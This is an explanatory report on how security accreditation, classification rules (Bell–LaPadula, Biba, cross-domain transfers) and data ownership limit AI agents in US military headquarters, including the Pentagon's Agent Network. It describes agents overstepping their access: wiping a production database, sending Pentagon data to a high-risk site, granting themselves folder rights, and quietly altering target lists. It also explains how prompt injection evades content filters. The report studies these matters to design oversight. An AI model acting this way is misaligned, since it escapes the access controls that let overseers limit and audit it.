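# Security accreditation, classification and data silos as limits on military AI agents

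## What an AI agent in a headquarters does, and how it is approved for a military network

American military headquarters have begun to use AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps and can use other programs, as well as answering questions. Three limits determine what an agent can read and change. First, an official must allow its system onto a military network after a security review, a process called accreditation. Second, the system must be permitted to handle the data's classification level. Third, the data owner, the office that holds a dataset and decides who may use it, must give the agent access.

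All three limits are older than AI agents. Governments created them to protect secrets and keep intruders out of their computers, not to decide how much of a staff's judgment a machine should exercise. They still affect how much it can exercise, because software cannot take over staff work without access to the data. Many people who field military software regard the limits as costly obstacles. One can also regard them as a real safeguard against machines gradually taking over staff decisions, or as only a delay.

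### What a staff makes, and what an agent adds

A headquarters consists of a commander and a staff, and the staff mostly produces documents. Planners write plans for how a force could reach an objective, and orders for units to carry out. Intelligence and operations officers keep target lists. Logistics officers write supply estimates, which cover how much fuel, ammunition and food an operation will use and whether enough can arrive in time. For each document, staff spend hours reading other people's reports and copying figures from one system into another.

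AI has already taken over some of that reading. US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo around the world. During Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran that began in February 2026, it put data scientists on the floor of its operations center for the first time. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they built roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks. One tool read incoming State Department cables for the command's political adviser and summarized those about matters such as bases and overflight. The team then gave it the records of aircraft and cargo movements. Each morning the commander could ask for a summary of the last 24 hours and get it in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. Both figures come from Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, who was describing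 his own team's work.

A chatbot could write such a summary if somebody pasted in the records. An agent can fetch the records itself, notice that one unit has not reported, query a second database, run a calculation and put the result into a document. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* gives two examples of an agent's work, running a scheduled search and executing an email campaign. The search needs only read access, but the email campaign needs write access, which is permission to change records, send messages or start actions in another system. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One about a firm whose agent wiped a live production database, which an agent with read-only access to that database could not have done.

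The Pentagon introduced agents on its unclassified networks first, with classified and top-secret networks to follow. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that it started there because most of the users are on those networks. Within five weeks, personnel had built over 100,000 semi-autonomous agents with Google's tool, for jobs ranging from analyzing images to drafting reports. That number comes from an event promoter's page, Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, which cites a Breaking Defense report based on an unnamed Pentagon source. It is consistent with a defense intelligence security official's statement to Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

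### Agent Network

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced a more ambitious project on June 25, 2026. According to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department expects this to change battle management, decision support and targeting. Perez, of the trade publication MeriTalk, writes that the agents will also recommend courses of action. They will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting, and people are to keep supervisory roles.

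The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The builders include Lumbra, which supplies orchestration software to coordinate the work of several agents, and Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and other data streams for commanders and speeds up targeting. Maven is already widely used in American headquarters. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

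The Pentagon says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It has also promised testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development. The assurance about targets covers the last step of a long process. Software that scans thousands of reports and shows a commander a few options has already filtered out the rest, and the assurance does not address that filtering. The Pentagon's announcement did not state whether the agents have write access to any system. It did describe a standing search across both intelligence and operational systems, which is enough to run into the limits set by accreditation, classification and data silos.

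### The networks and the impact levels

The American military separates its networks by the classification of the data they carry. NIPRNet, the Non-Secure Internet Protocol Router Network, handles unclassified work, including ordinary email. SIPRNet, its secret counterpart, carries most operational planning. A third network, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top-secret intelligence. An agent on one network can open a file from another only after a cross-domain transfer, a controlled movement of data between networks of different classification.

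Most new AI products run in a cloud, meaning data centers whose computers many customers share. The Pentagon grades clouds separately, by impact level (IL), which reflects how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if somebody stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security requirements for the Pentagon's computer systems, defines four levels. DISA's companion volume for program managers, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), lists the same four.

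| Level | Data | Usual route for Pentagon users |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but law or policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard it | NIPRNet |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified "national security systems" | NIPRNet |
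| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet |
| "IL7" | In common usage, the grade above secret | Not in DISA's guide |

The numbering skips 1 and 3 because DISA merged those levels into levels 2 and 4 and kept the old numbers, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a guide from a company that sells approved cloud hosting.

DISA does not define an IL7, although Pentagon officials use the term for the level above IL6. In May 2026 they announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and several other companies to put AI products into "Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 network environments". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes IL7 only as supporting highly restricted data. DISA's guide covers classifications up to secret, leaves missions above that to other Pentagon policies, and notes that the intelligence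 community offers approved cloud services at the higher classifications. An early edition had a section on clouds "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it in 2016 to avoid confusion and possible inaccuracy, according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. A newer edition, from December 2025, still has four levels, according to Knox Systems. IL7 is therefore a working name for real and heavily protected environments, and DISA's guide does not list the requirements a product had to meet to be used in them.

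The boundary between IL4 and IL5 is defined, but people interpret the definition differently. Both levels hold sensitive but unclassified data. IL5 applies if the system counts as a national security system, and its requirements are stricter and more expensive. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study of military software approval for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the disagreement to the term "national security system". One test is whether a system is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". Some guidance lets commanders apply this test to their own systems, which they tend to consider critical. DISA also allows for IL5 when the information's owner considers extra protection necessary, and leaves the decision to the official who categorizes the information. Two headquarters could therefore put similar planning data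 at different levels, and an agent allowed in one would be prohibited in the other.

### One planning agent, seven steps

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protecting its computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned that duty into a procedure, the Risk Management Framework, with seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize, and monitor. The procedure leads to an authority to operate (ATO), a signed decision to accept a system's security risk and let the system run. A senior government official, called the authorizing official, signs the ATO and is accountable for that risk.

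In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new scheme, which MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* presents as the framework's replacement. The *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the Pentagon's chief information officer, shows more continuity. Each of its five phases (design, build, test, onboard, operations) corresponds to one or more of the framework's seven steps.

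Suppose the logistics staff of a regional headquarters wants a planning agent. Every night the agent would read units' fuel and ammunition reports on the secret network, estimate which units will run short, and draft a plan for moving stocks. A government program manager runs the project and a software company builds the agent. The agent is hypothetical, but it meets difficulties that Carroll collected from audits, congressional testimony and people who have been through the approval process. Carroll looked for reliable figures on how long each step takes and found none, so the account is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

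To prepare, the headquarters and the service above it set their own rules for the review, and the program manager finds out what those rules are and who can sign the approval. The Pentagon's chief information officer delegates authority to the services and the combatant commands, which appoint authorizing officials by mission or by technology. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of these officials, with different forms and expectations, and no consolidated directory exists. The program manager therefore has to ask around to learn, for example, whether a supply-planning agent belongs to the official for logistics or the one for enterprise IT. Some managers look for whichever official seems likely to want the least paperwork, a practice called "authorizing official shopping".

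The program manager then categorizes the system by the most sensitive data it will hold. Stock reports from units in the field are secret, so the agent needs an IL6 cloud. The company also wants an unclassified copy of the system for writing and testing new versions. That copy needs its own ATO, and there is disagreement over whether to build it to IL4 or IL5. Carroll found that most programs have built such copies to IL5 whether or not the rules require it, because moving up to IL5 partway through is worse than starting there.

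Next, the program manager and the company select the security controls, the individual safeguards that the system must have. NIST's catalogue contains over 1,000. Most military systems need several hundred of them, and the authorizing official must agree to the list. A typical control is specific. DISA, for instance, limits privileged users to three failed log-in attempts, after which an administrator must unlock the account. NIST intended organizations to tailor the list to their mission. Some officials will accept a small critical set at first, while others want every control in place before they sign, partly because they fear that a program will stop doing security work once it is approved.

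The company implements the controls and uploads scan results, access policies and descriptions of procedure as evidence. If it builds the agent inside a platform that the government has already approved, the program can claim inherited controls, which are security requirements that count as met because the platform already meets them. Carroll says these can exceed 80 percent of the required total for software designed to run on such a platform, while Knox Systems puts the share at 60 to 80 percent for its own customers. Inheritance moves the work elsewhere, and under NIST's framework someone remains accountable for the inherited controls. DISA points out that the agent also inherits any security risk remaining in the cloud service.

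Inheritance probably explains much of the speed of recent projects. Samuelson told his team at Transcom to produce a first working version of each tool within 24 hours, and the team deployed everything inside the Maven Smart System. A team cannot take a new system through several hundred controls in a day. The 100,000 agents that personnel built with Google's tool presumably also ran under the platform's existing approval, since 100,000 separate reviews in five weeks seem implausible. Carroll names Palantir's Foundry among the approved platforms, so Agent Network, which builds on Palantir's work, may well start with many of the controls already met.

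An assessor, who may work for the authorizing official or for an independent contractor, now checks whether the planning agent's controls are in place, "operating as intended, and producing the desired results", in NIST's wording. "Results" here means the results of the controls. Whether the agent's fuel estimates are accurate is a matter for capability evaluation, which tests whether a system does its task correctly, under what conditions, and how it fails. In Carroll's example, the assessor has a week or two to read the documents, interview staff and confirm that the system matches its description.

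Only the authorizing official can grant an ATO. Contractors may assess the risk, but the law requires a government official to accept it. The official can sign the package, refuse it, or send it back for more documents. Packages wait in a queue at this stage, sometimes for months. An ATO can last up to three years, but a program whose funding is certain for only one year may get a one-year ATO.

Software in a commercial cloud needs two authorizations, and the ATO is the second. First, an accredited outside firm assesses the cloud service, and DISA's authorizing official then grants it a provisional authorization for a given impact level. That authorization means the cloud is fit to hold data at that level, but it does not let a headquarters put a particular agent there. The official responsible for the planning agent must still weigh the cloud's remaining risks against this use and sign the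 ATO.

After the authorizing official signs, the program manager, the company and the official's staff monitor the system for as long as it runs. They track changes and may have to send significant ones back to the official. Carroll notes that "significant" has no precise definition and that program managers exploit the vagueness or suffer from it, depending on how badly their users need the update. With an agent, the word has to cover more than software patches. The company may swap in a new AI model, and the staff may rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to another database. Any of these changes could alter what the agent does, and a program manager in a hurry could plausibly call each of them routine.

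### Why one approval is not enough

The planning agent now has its ATO, and the medical staff would like to use it to plan the evacuation of casualties. They may still need a second ATO for the same software in the same building, because the framework evaluates people, procedures and technology together, in one system and for one mission. Medical planning involves different users, records and possible errors, and a weakness that is tolerable when the tool schedules fuel trucks may not be when it handles the wounded. Carroll describes the belief that an approved product is approved for everyone as a common misconception among program managers and contractors.

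Under DISA's rules, an ATO from an official in one component of the Pentagon, such as the Army, permits use only within that component. Through reciprocity, another organization can accept the existing security assessment instead of conducting a new one. DISA can also designate a cloud product as an enterprise service, and any component may then rely on its ATO. Otherwise, reciprocity depends on the second organization's official, who must find out that the earlier assessment exists, get permission to read it, and decide whether someone else's tolerance for risk is acceptable. Officials have little to gain by agreeing, and Carroll reports that program offices often give up and start a new package.

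Intelligence data falls under a different chain of authority. Suppose logistics planners want their agent to route convoys away from likely attacks, which requires it to read raw intelligence reports. These reports are typically sensitive compartmented information, a category with special handling rules that protect sources and methods. The chief information officer under the Director of National Intelligence, rather than the Pentagon, governs this data and delegates approval to the intelligence agencies, so the agent needs an intelligence-community ATO as well as the military one. A few military officials hold delegations from both sides, and they must follow both sets of rules and answer to both chief information officers. Carroll expects the double requirement to become a more frequent bottleneck as more military software uses raw intelligence. Agent Network, whose agents are meant to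 scan both intelligence and operational systems, is the sort of project that would face it.

Even two signatures do not give the agent access to data, so an approved agent can be on the right network, at the right classification, and still have very little to read. The ammunition figures may belong to one office, the truck schedules to another and the port records to a third, and each can decline to open its database. A data silo is a dataset that other offices' systems cannot readily reach, for technical, legal or organizational reasons.

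### Autonomy creep

Autonomy creep happens when machines gradually take over judgments from people without any single decision to allow it. The planning agent is an example of how this could happen in an ordinary office.

In its first months, the agent writes a nightly summary of fuel and ammunition reports, and officers check the originals when a figure looks odd. Then somebody asks it to rank the units by need, so that the staff doesn't have to argue about the order at the morning meeting. The staff starts at the top of the ranking and seldom gets to the bottom. Later the agent drafts the order that sends out the trucks, and an officer reads it, changes a word or two and signs. By then the software is in effect choosing which unit does not get enough supplies, although no commander ever decided that it should.

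Transcom's morning briefing, as Samuelson described it to Vincent, summarizes what moved and what was late. Agent Network's agents are meant to go further and recommend courses of action from the start. The Pentagon decided that openly, so it is not strictly creep, but creep would occur if commanders began routinely accepting the first option on the screen.

The three limits would apply to some of the planning agent's steps along this path but not others. To send the order rather than only draft it, the agent would have to be granted write access to the system that carries orders. If the ranking drew on another office's maintenance records, that office would have to agree. But ranking units from the reports the agent already summarizes requires no new network, classification or dataset, and no new signature unless the authorizing official hears of the change and thinks it significant. Whether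 the limits stop autonomy creep or only postpone it depends a good deal on how many of its steps need new approval, as sending the order would.

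## How classification and data ownership limit what an agent can read and write

An authority to operate allows the planning agent to run on the secret network. Classification rules and data owners then limit what it can read and change from there. The rules control how information moves between levels, while data owners control the files and databases within a level. The classification rules have had a mathematical form since the 1970s, which makes it fairly easy to see what they do and do not prevent.

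### The Bell–LaPadula model

A computer that holds both secret and unclassified files needs a rule for which programs may touch which files. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, published the first part of an answer at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works for the US government. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the finished model in more familiar notation. In simplified form, every program has a level L(program) and every document has a level L(document), running from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. Two rules connect them:

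- No reading up: a program may read a document only if L(program) ≥ L(document).
- No writing down: a program may write to a document only if L(program) ≤ L(document).

To read a document and also change it, a program must satisfy both conditions, so the two levels have to be equal.

The ban on reading up keeps people from reading files above their clearance. The ban on writing down is less obvious, because people break it all the time. An officer who has read a secret report may later write an unclassified email, and the military trusts the officer to leave the secret out. Bell and LaPadula did not want to extend that trust to software, because a malicious program working for a cleared officer could legitimately read a secret file and then copy it into an unclassified one. The ban prevents this without anyone having to inspect the program. Their model exempts only "trusted" programs, which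 can be relied on to put information in correctly labeled files.

An AI agent is close to the case Bell and LaPadula had in mind, even if nobody built it to be malicious. Its output depends on what it reads, so an outsider can manipulate it by hiding instructions in a document it will later open, an attack called prompt injection. Nobody can yet inspect a large AI model and confirm that it will keep every secret out of a summary. It is hard to see how such an agent could qualify as trusted in Bell and LaPadula's sense.

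The model also distinguishes a user's clearance, which is the highest level the user may see, from the level at which the user is currently working. An officer cleared for top secret who is using a secret terminal is working at secret. Likewise, the planning agent works at the level of its network, whatever clearances its users hold.

### The Biba model

Bell and LaPadula's rules allow an unclassified program to write into a secret document, even though it could ruin the document, because information then flows upward and no secrets leak.

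Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, took up this problem for the Air Force in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba argued that malicious changes to crucial information can matter more than its disclosure. His example was a database of interstate transport routes that many harmless programs use and that military logistics programs depend on in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read it, but very few should be able to change it. No secrecy level can achieve both, since a low level leaves the database open to changes and a high one hides it from people who need it.

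Biba therefore gave programs and documents a second label, an integrity level I, based on the damage that sabotage of the data could cause. The inequalities then point the other way:

- No reading down: a program may read a document only if I(program) ≤ I(document).
- No writing up: a program may write to a document only if I(program) ≥ I(document).

A program may thus rely only on data at least as trustworthy as itself and change only data no more important than itself. The two labels have to be separate because, with one label for both purposes, a program could read and write only at exactly its own level, and the planning agent could never use an unclassified fuel figure.

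Biba also considered a version in which a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. An agent that read a public web page would then lose the right to edit the supply plan. Biba called this "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lock itself out of files it needed, and only a restart would restore access. A looser version lets a program read anything and keep its level, as long as it checks its own inputs. Giving write access to an agent that reads outside text amounts to choosing the looser version and relying on the AI model to do the checking.

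Classification, like the Bell-LaPadula model, is meant to prevent unauthorized disclosure. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets the government's classification system, defines each level by the harm that such disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: "exceptionally grave damage" to national security for top secret, "serious damage" for secret, and "damage" for confidential. The levels do not depend on the harm that altering the information could cause, so the risk that a wrong number in a fuel table could strand a brigade is no reason under the order to give the table a higher level.

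The same order also tells agencies to ensure the integrity of information on their classified systems, and DISA's impact levels take account of harm from alteration. But agencies meet those duties through security controls, such as passwords, logs and backups, and a document's classification label doesn't indicate how carefully anyone protects it against changes. Biba observed in 1977 that Pentagon policy called for data integrity but that people had interpreted it as a policy about disclosure.

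### Moving data between networks

Bell and LaPadula described one computer with files at several classification levels. The military mostly keeps the levels on separate networks, so even data that is allowed to move between levels needs a connection between networks. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) covers these connections, and CSIAC (2024), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity, still listed it as the governing policy.

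Some equipment only lets a person view several networks from one desk. According to slides presented to the NDIA, a defense industry association, the user's keystrokes and mouse movements go to the less classified network, but no user data moves between the two. An officer could look up an unclassified fuel figure this way and retype it on the secret network. An agent needs equipment that moves data between networks, and such equipment can combine three safeguards.

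A one-way link is typically an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can travel up but physically cannot come back. A content filter checks each file against rules that people set in advance, such as which formats are allowed, which values may appear in each field, and which markings the file must carry. For data going down, the policy also defines a "reliable human review", in which somebody who knows the subject checks that the material meets the security rules for release.

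Moving data up to a more classified network is easier because the main danger is a harmful file, which software can detect. A filter can reject programs hidden in a spreadsheet, and if something bad gets through, administrators can often delete it. Moving data down to a less classified network risks disclosing a secret, which nobody can undo. Detecting the secret also requires understanding the content. A filter can handle a table of positions and times because the expected contents of each field can be defined in advance. It can do much less with prose, because an agent might describe a secret plan without using any of the words the filter checks for.

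Upward transfers can still harm an AI agent. An unclassified document can carry a prompt injection as plain text, which a filter that looks for malicious code may well let through. The secrecy rules allow the agent to read such a document freely, although Biba's rules would require it to treat the document as less trustworthy than its own records.

A query can itself reveal sensitive information. If the planning agent asks an unclassified database how much fuel is stored near a particular airfield, someone who sees the query could guess where the military intends to fly. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, sending the query counts as writing down, so it needs the same protection as any other downward transfer. The usual workaround is to copy the whole fuel table up to the agent's classification level on a schedule and let the agent search the copy. However, the copy won't include changes made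 since the last transfer.

Each crossing between networks needs its own approval, in addition to the agent's ATO. The information owner specifies the types of data, the direction of transfer, the classification at each end and the filtering. The headquarters is supposed to use an existing shared service where one meets the need. An authorizing official accepts the risk of running the equipment, and a Pentagon-wide risk committee or its delegate separately decides whether to open the connection, since a leak could affect everyone on both networks. The information owner must confirm every year that the mission still requires the connection. In urgent cases, the chair of a working group can approve a temporary connection while the full request is reviewed.

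Some transfers between classification levels have become much faster. For years DISA's programmers burned data onto CDs to carry it between unclassified and classified systems. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reported that in June 2025 DISA had approval for an automated connection between its IL5 and IL6 software factories, the platforms on which teams build and test programs. A company that writes updates on an unclassified copy of the planning agent could use a connection like this to deliver them. The connection would not give the agent access to new operational data, because approval covers only particular data flows.

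### Need-to-know, compartments and compilation

Under Obama's order, a person may have access to classified information only after an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and an official has determined that they have a need-to-know, meaning that they require the specific information for a lawful and authorized government task. A secret clearance therefore does not give its holder access to all information classified as secret.

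Compartments add need-to-know to a document's level, which then combines a rank, such as secret, with a set of compartments. Compartment A might cover reports from one spy network, and B images from one satellite. To read a document, an agent needs an equal or higher rank and every compartment in the document's set, so an agent with secret and A cannot read a document marked secret and B. Rushby notes that Bell and LaPadula's model covers this case, because it requires only that some levels rank above others and allows two levels to be incomparable.

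If an agent summarizes two documents from different compartments, the summary takes both compartments and the higher of the two classification levels, so fewer people are allowed to read it than either source. Early secure computers relabeled each file to the highest level currently in use, which raised the classification of material over time. A dictionary consulted while writing a top-secret briefing would become top secret. A planning agent that reads widely and labels cautiously could likewise raise the classification of a staff's ordinary paperwork.

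The most closely guarded information is held in special access programs, which senior officials may create when the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal access rules are not enough. Under the order, the number of people in each program should be "reasonably small". An agent that serves a whole headquarters is a poor fit for such a program unless the program's members have a separate copy.

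Compilation raises the opposite problem, because the labels on individual items can understate how sensitive the items are together. The order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. For example, tanker aircraft schedules, canceled leave and a bulk order of desert tires might each be harmless but could together reveal the date and place of an operation.

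Bell and LaPadula's rules cannot detect when unclassified documents together reveal something sensitive. The highest label among a hundred unclassified documents is unclassified, so a program that computes labels from its sources will mark the combined result unclassified too. A person who assembled the documents over a week might notice what they had begun to reveal, but an agent can assemble them in seconds, and the rules allow each read. The planning agent poses less risk because its results stay on the secret network. The risk is greater with the many agents that Pentagon staff have built on the unclassified networks.

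Carroll proposes agents that would collect security assessments from across the government so that officials could reuse them, but warns that anyone who got into such an agent would find many systems' weaknesses in one place. Carroll would therefore start with a trial on low-impact unclassified systems, have a joint task force audit the agents, and permanently exclude nuclear command and control.

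Under the order, an employee who produces information that seems to need classification, but who lacks the authority to classify it, must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. People who summarize classified information must carry over its markings, list the sources if there are several, identify themselves by name or personal identifier, and take training at least every two years. The order does not specify how these rules apply when software writes the summary. The safest reading is that the officer who issues the summary is responsible for its markings. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a trial of AI in the Pentagon's classification processes, so software may take over part of this work too.

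### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent has to log in as somebody, and the choice affects both what it can open and what investigators can find out afterwards.

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent its user's permissions. Biba described this as the natural design for ordinary programs, whose rights should derive from their user's. The agent can then open everything the officer can, including mailboxes and old project folders that have nothing to do with fuel. Officers tend to have access to far more than they ever look at. That is tolerable partly because they have little time to go through it all, but an agent would have enough time to do so.

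When an agent uses an officer's login, the log shows the officer's name whether the officer or the agent opened a file. Under the classification order, people who negligently disclose secrets face sanctions from a reprimand to removal, and an officer whose agent caused a leak would have trouble showing which actions were the agent's. Collins (2026), in *It's 100 percent a national security threat*, reports that an Accenture contractor linked an AI agent to a secure Pentagon network and later sent data to a website considered high-risk. The article's advice, "Stop giving AI agents your credentials", suggests that the agent was using the contractor's login.

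Alternatively, administrators can give the agent its own account and restrict it to the few folders its job requires. The log then separates the agent's actions from everyone else's. But users may be able to use the agent to get information from folders they can't open themselves. Suppose the agent's account can open the medical folder but a logistics major's account can't. The major can learn what is in the folder by asking the agent, and the log may record only that the agent opened it.

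Ron Wilcom, an executive at the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, describes the same failure across classification levels in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*. In his example, an AI system indexes documents at several levels and finds a highly relevant one that the analyst is not cleared to see. The analyst never opens the document, but the system leaks its contents by summarizing it.

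A safer design lets the agent open only the files that both the user and the agent's own account may open. The major's agent could then open the fuel folder and nothing else. Wilcom recommends attaching the classification, compartments and access list to every passage of text in a single index and filtering each search by the user's rights. Wilcom says the usual alternative, a separate store for each category, duplicates data and loses context, but does not mention its advantage: a mislabeled passage or a faulty filter in a single index exposes the secret directly, whereas with separate stores somebody first has to put the document in the wrong one.

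Wilcom wants the log to record who asked what, which model ran, what data it retrieved and which filters applied. For an agent with write access, investigators would also need the old and new versions of whatever it changed, and the name of anyone who approved the change.

Requiring both permissions is harder when the agent runs without a user, as the planning agent does on its overnight schedule. Obama's order gives access to "a person", and software cannot sign a nondisclosure agreement, so the need-to-know presumably has to belong to the people who will read the result. If twelve officers receive the morning summary, the cautious choice is to use only the files that all twelve may open, but a busy staff might prefer to run the agent with the permissions of its most senior member.

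### How data owners grant or refuse access

Within the secret network, the planning agent still needs permission from the offices that hold the data. The maintenance office, for example, keeps the repair records that show which trucks can drive. It can refuse the agent access, send the staff a weekly spreadsheet, open a read-only account to a few tables, or give the agent write access so that it can book repairs. The choice affects the agent's plans. If the agent relies on the weekly spreadsheet, it may assign a truck that has broken down since the spreadsheet was sent.

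Biba used almost this situation to explain permissions that an owner controls. User A owns a database that user B wants to read. A does not trust B to leave the contents alone, so A grants read-only access and must be able to withdraw it if B misuses it. Neither user can change a classification through the computer, but an owner's permission can change at any time, and Biba pointed out that people other than the owner may be able to change it. On Multics, the operating system in Biba's study, anybody who could modify a folder could give themselves access to the files inside. An agent with administrator rights over a shared folder might likewise be able to give itself more access.

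A data owner's legal power to refuse access is narrower than its practical power. Under the classification order, an agency can mark information so that others need its consent before passing it on to another agency. The whole Defense Department counts as one agency for this purpose, except where intelligence sources and methods are involved. The Army therefore cannot use this provision to keep ordinary operational data from the Navy, but it can dispute the need-to-know or decline to create an account.

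When the data is on another network, its owner also has to describe the data flow before anyone can approve a connection, so an owner who never completes the paperwork effectively denies access. Carroll quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying in 2026 that the Pentagon now treats barriers to data sharing as operational risks.

### A planning agent's requests, one by one

In the table, the logistics staff's agent already has an ATO on the secret network and may read the supply reports in its own folder. It also needs to read data on fuel stocks from the unclassified network and enemy positions from the top-secret one, and to post a draft order. "Filtered" means the data can cross only through an approved connection that inspects it.

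| What the agent tries to do | Result | Which limit decides, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Read units' supply reports on the secret network | Allowed | The levels match, and the data owner has given access |
| Read a scheduled copy of fuel stocks from the unclassified network | Filtered | Classification permits reading down; the transfer needs its own approval and the owner's description of the flow |
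| Send a live query to the unclassified fuel database | Blocked, unless an approved connection checks each query | Classification: the query could reveal a secret plan |
| Read enemy positions on the top-secret network | Blocked | Classification: no reading up |
| Read a secret-level version of those positions that intelligence officers have released | Filtered, with human review | Classification: the data moves down, and the intelligence agency must agree to release it |
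| Read truck repair records on the secret network | Blocked until the maintenance office agrees | Data ownership: the levels match, but the agent has no account |
| Save a draft order in the logistics staff's folder | Allowed | The levels match, and the staff has given the agent write access to its folder |
| Post the draft in the secret system that carries orders | Blocked until that system's owner grants write access | Data ownership: classification permits it |
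| Send the order to a unit that has only the unclassified network | Blocked, unless officials clear a version for release | Classification: no writing down |

The agent can legitimately work around some of these refusals. The classification order encourages officials to prepare reports at the lowest possible level, and intelligence officers may be able to give the enemy's approximate positions at secret level by leaving out how they learned them. The planning agent would then have a usable picture of the threat, though it would be less precise than the original and arrive later. A human reviewer decides how much detail to include, and so influences the plan from outside the planning staff.

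Posting the draft order does not involve such a reviewer. Once the owner of the orders system grants write access, the agent can keep posting orders without sending anything across a boundary.

### Changing a target list within one level

Bell and LaPadula's two rules also allow an agent to change a target list on the secret network. If the agent and the list are both at secret, then L(agent) = L(list), and the agent satisfies both rules whatever it writes to the list. It could move a bridge from fortieth place to third, remove a building that an officer had added, or replace one set of coordinates with another. No secret leaves the network, so the filters at its edge have nothing to inspect. The agent could also change which unit moves first in an order, and the order would still be secret and in the right place.

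Biba's rules could prevent this. If officials gave the target list a higher integrity level than the agent, the agent could read the list but not change it. It could write suggestions in a separate file, and an officer would have to enter them in the list. The classification system has no integrity labels, so it is up to the list's owner to give the agent read-only access. The owner can later grant write access, perhaps because entering suggestions by hand has become tedious, without anyone having to reclassify a document or approve a new connection between networks.

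Even Biba's rules would protect the list only from programs that officials had reason to distrust. Biba assumed that a separate verification process had already checked that a program worked properly. If officials give an agent a high integrity level and it then ranks the targets badly, it breaks no rule in either model.

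## The case for removing the barriers

Most of these restrictions hinder a logistics staff because they leave its planning agent with out-of-date repair records and fuel figures. Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, describes the same difficulty in GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*. He says the hard part is adoption, which includes running AI "in the right enclave" (a suitably protected network) and giving it the material it needs. The Pentagon's leaders even consider the slow approvals and refusals a danger to the military in their own right, and have begun to remove them.

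### Hegseth's memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out this position on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum that serves as the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Commercial AI models improve so quickly that a military that takes years to approve one will fight with an obsolete version. His central judgment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers and users intend. On that reading, Hegseth accepts that some military AI will behave in unintended ways because he thinks moving too slowly would be worse.

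The "blockers" he wants to eliminate include obstacles to data sharing, ATOs, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. He wrote, some weeks before the war with Iran began, that officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war". He told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange with AI companies to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also started seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. One is Agent Network, which he describes as covering decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

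Hegseth had the under secretary for research and engineering set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. It can waive requirements that no statute imposes and escalate other obstacles for an immediate decision. In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters a few days later, Hegseth called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said it could take disputes to the deputy secretary, as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

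The Board has more power over some of the three limits than others. Federal law requires a government official to accept a system's security risk, so the Board cannot abolish the authorizing official's signature. It can waive many of the other requirements, such as a command's own forms or a policy that makes a program repeat another service's review. The Board has less power over classification, because Obama's executive order binds the defense secretary and a board beneath the secretary presumably cannot set it aside. The Board also does not control the intelligence agencies' separate approvals. Hegseth also ordered offices to share their data, so the maintenance office's refusal is probably the easiest of the planning agent's obstacles to remove, and the ban on reading top-secret positions is probably the hardest.

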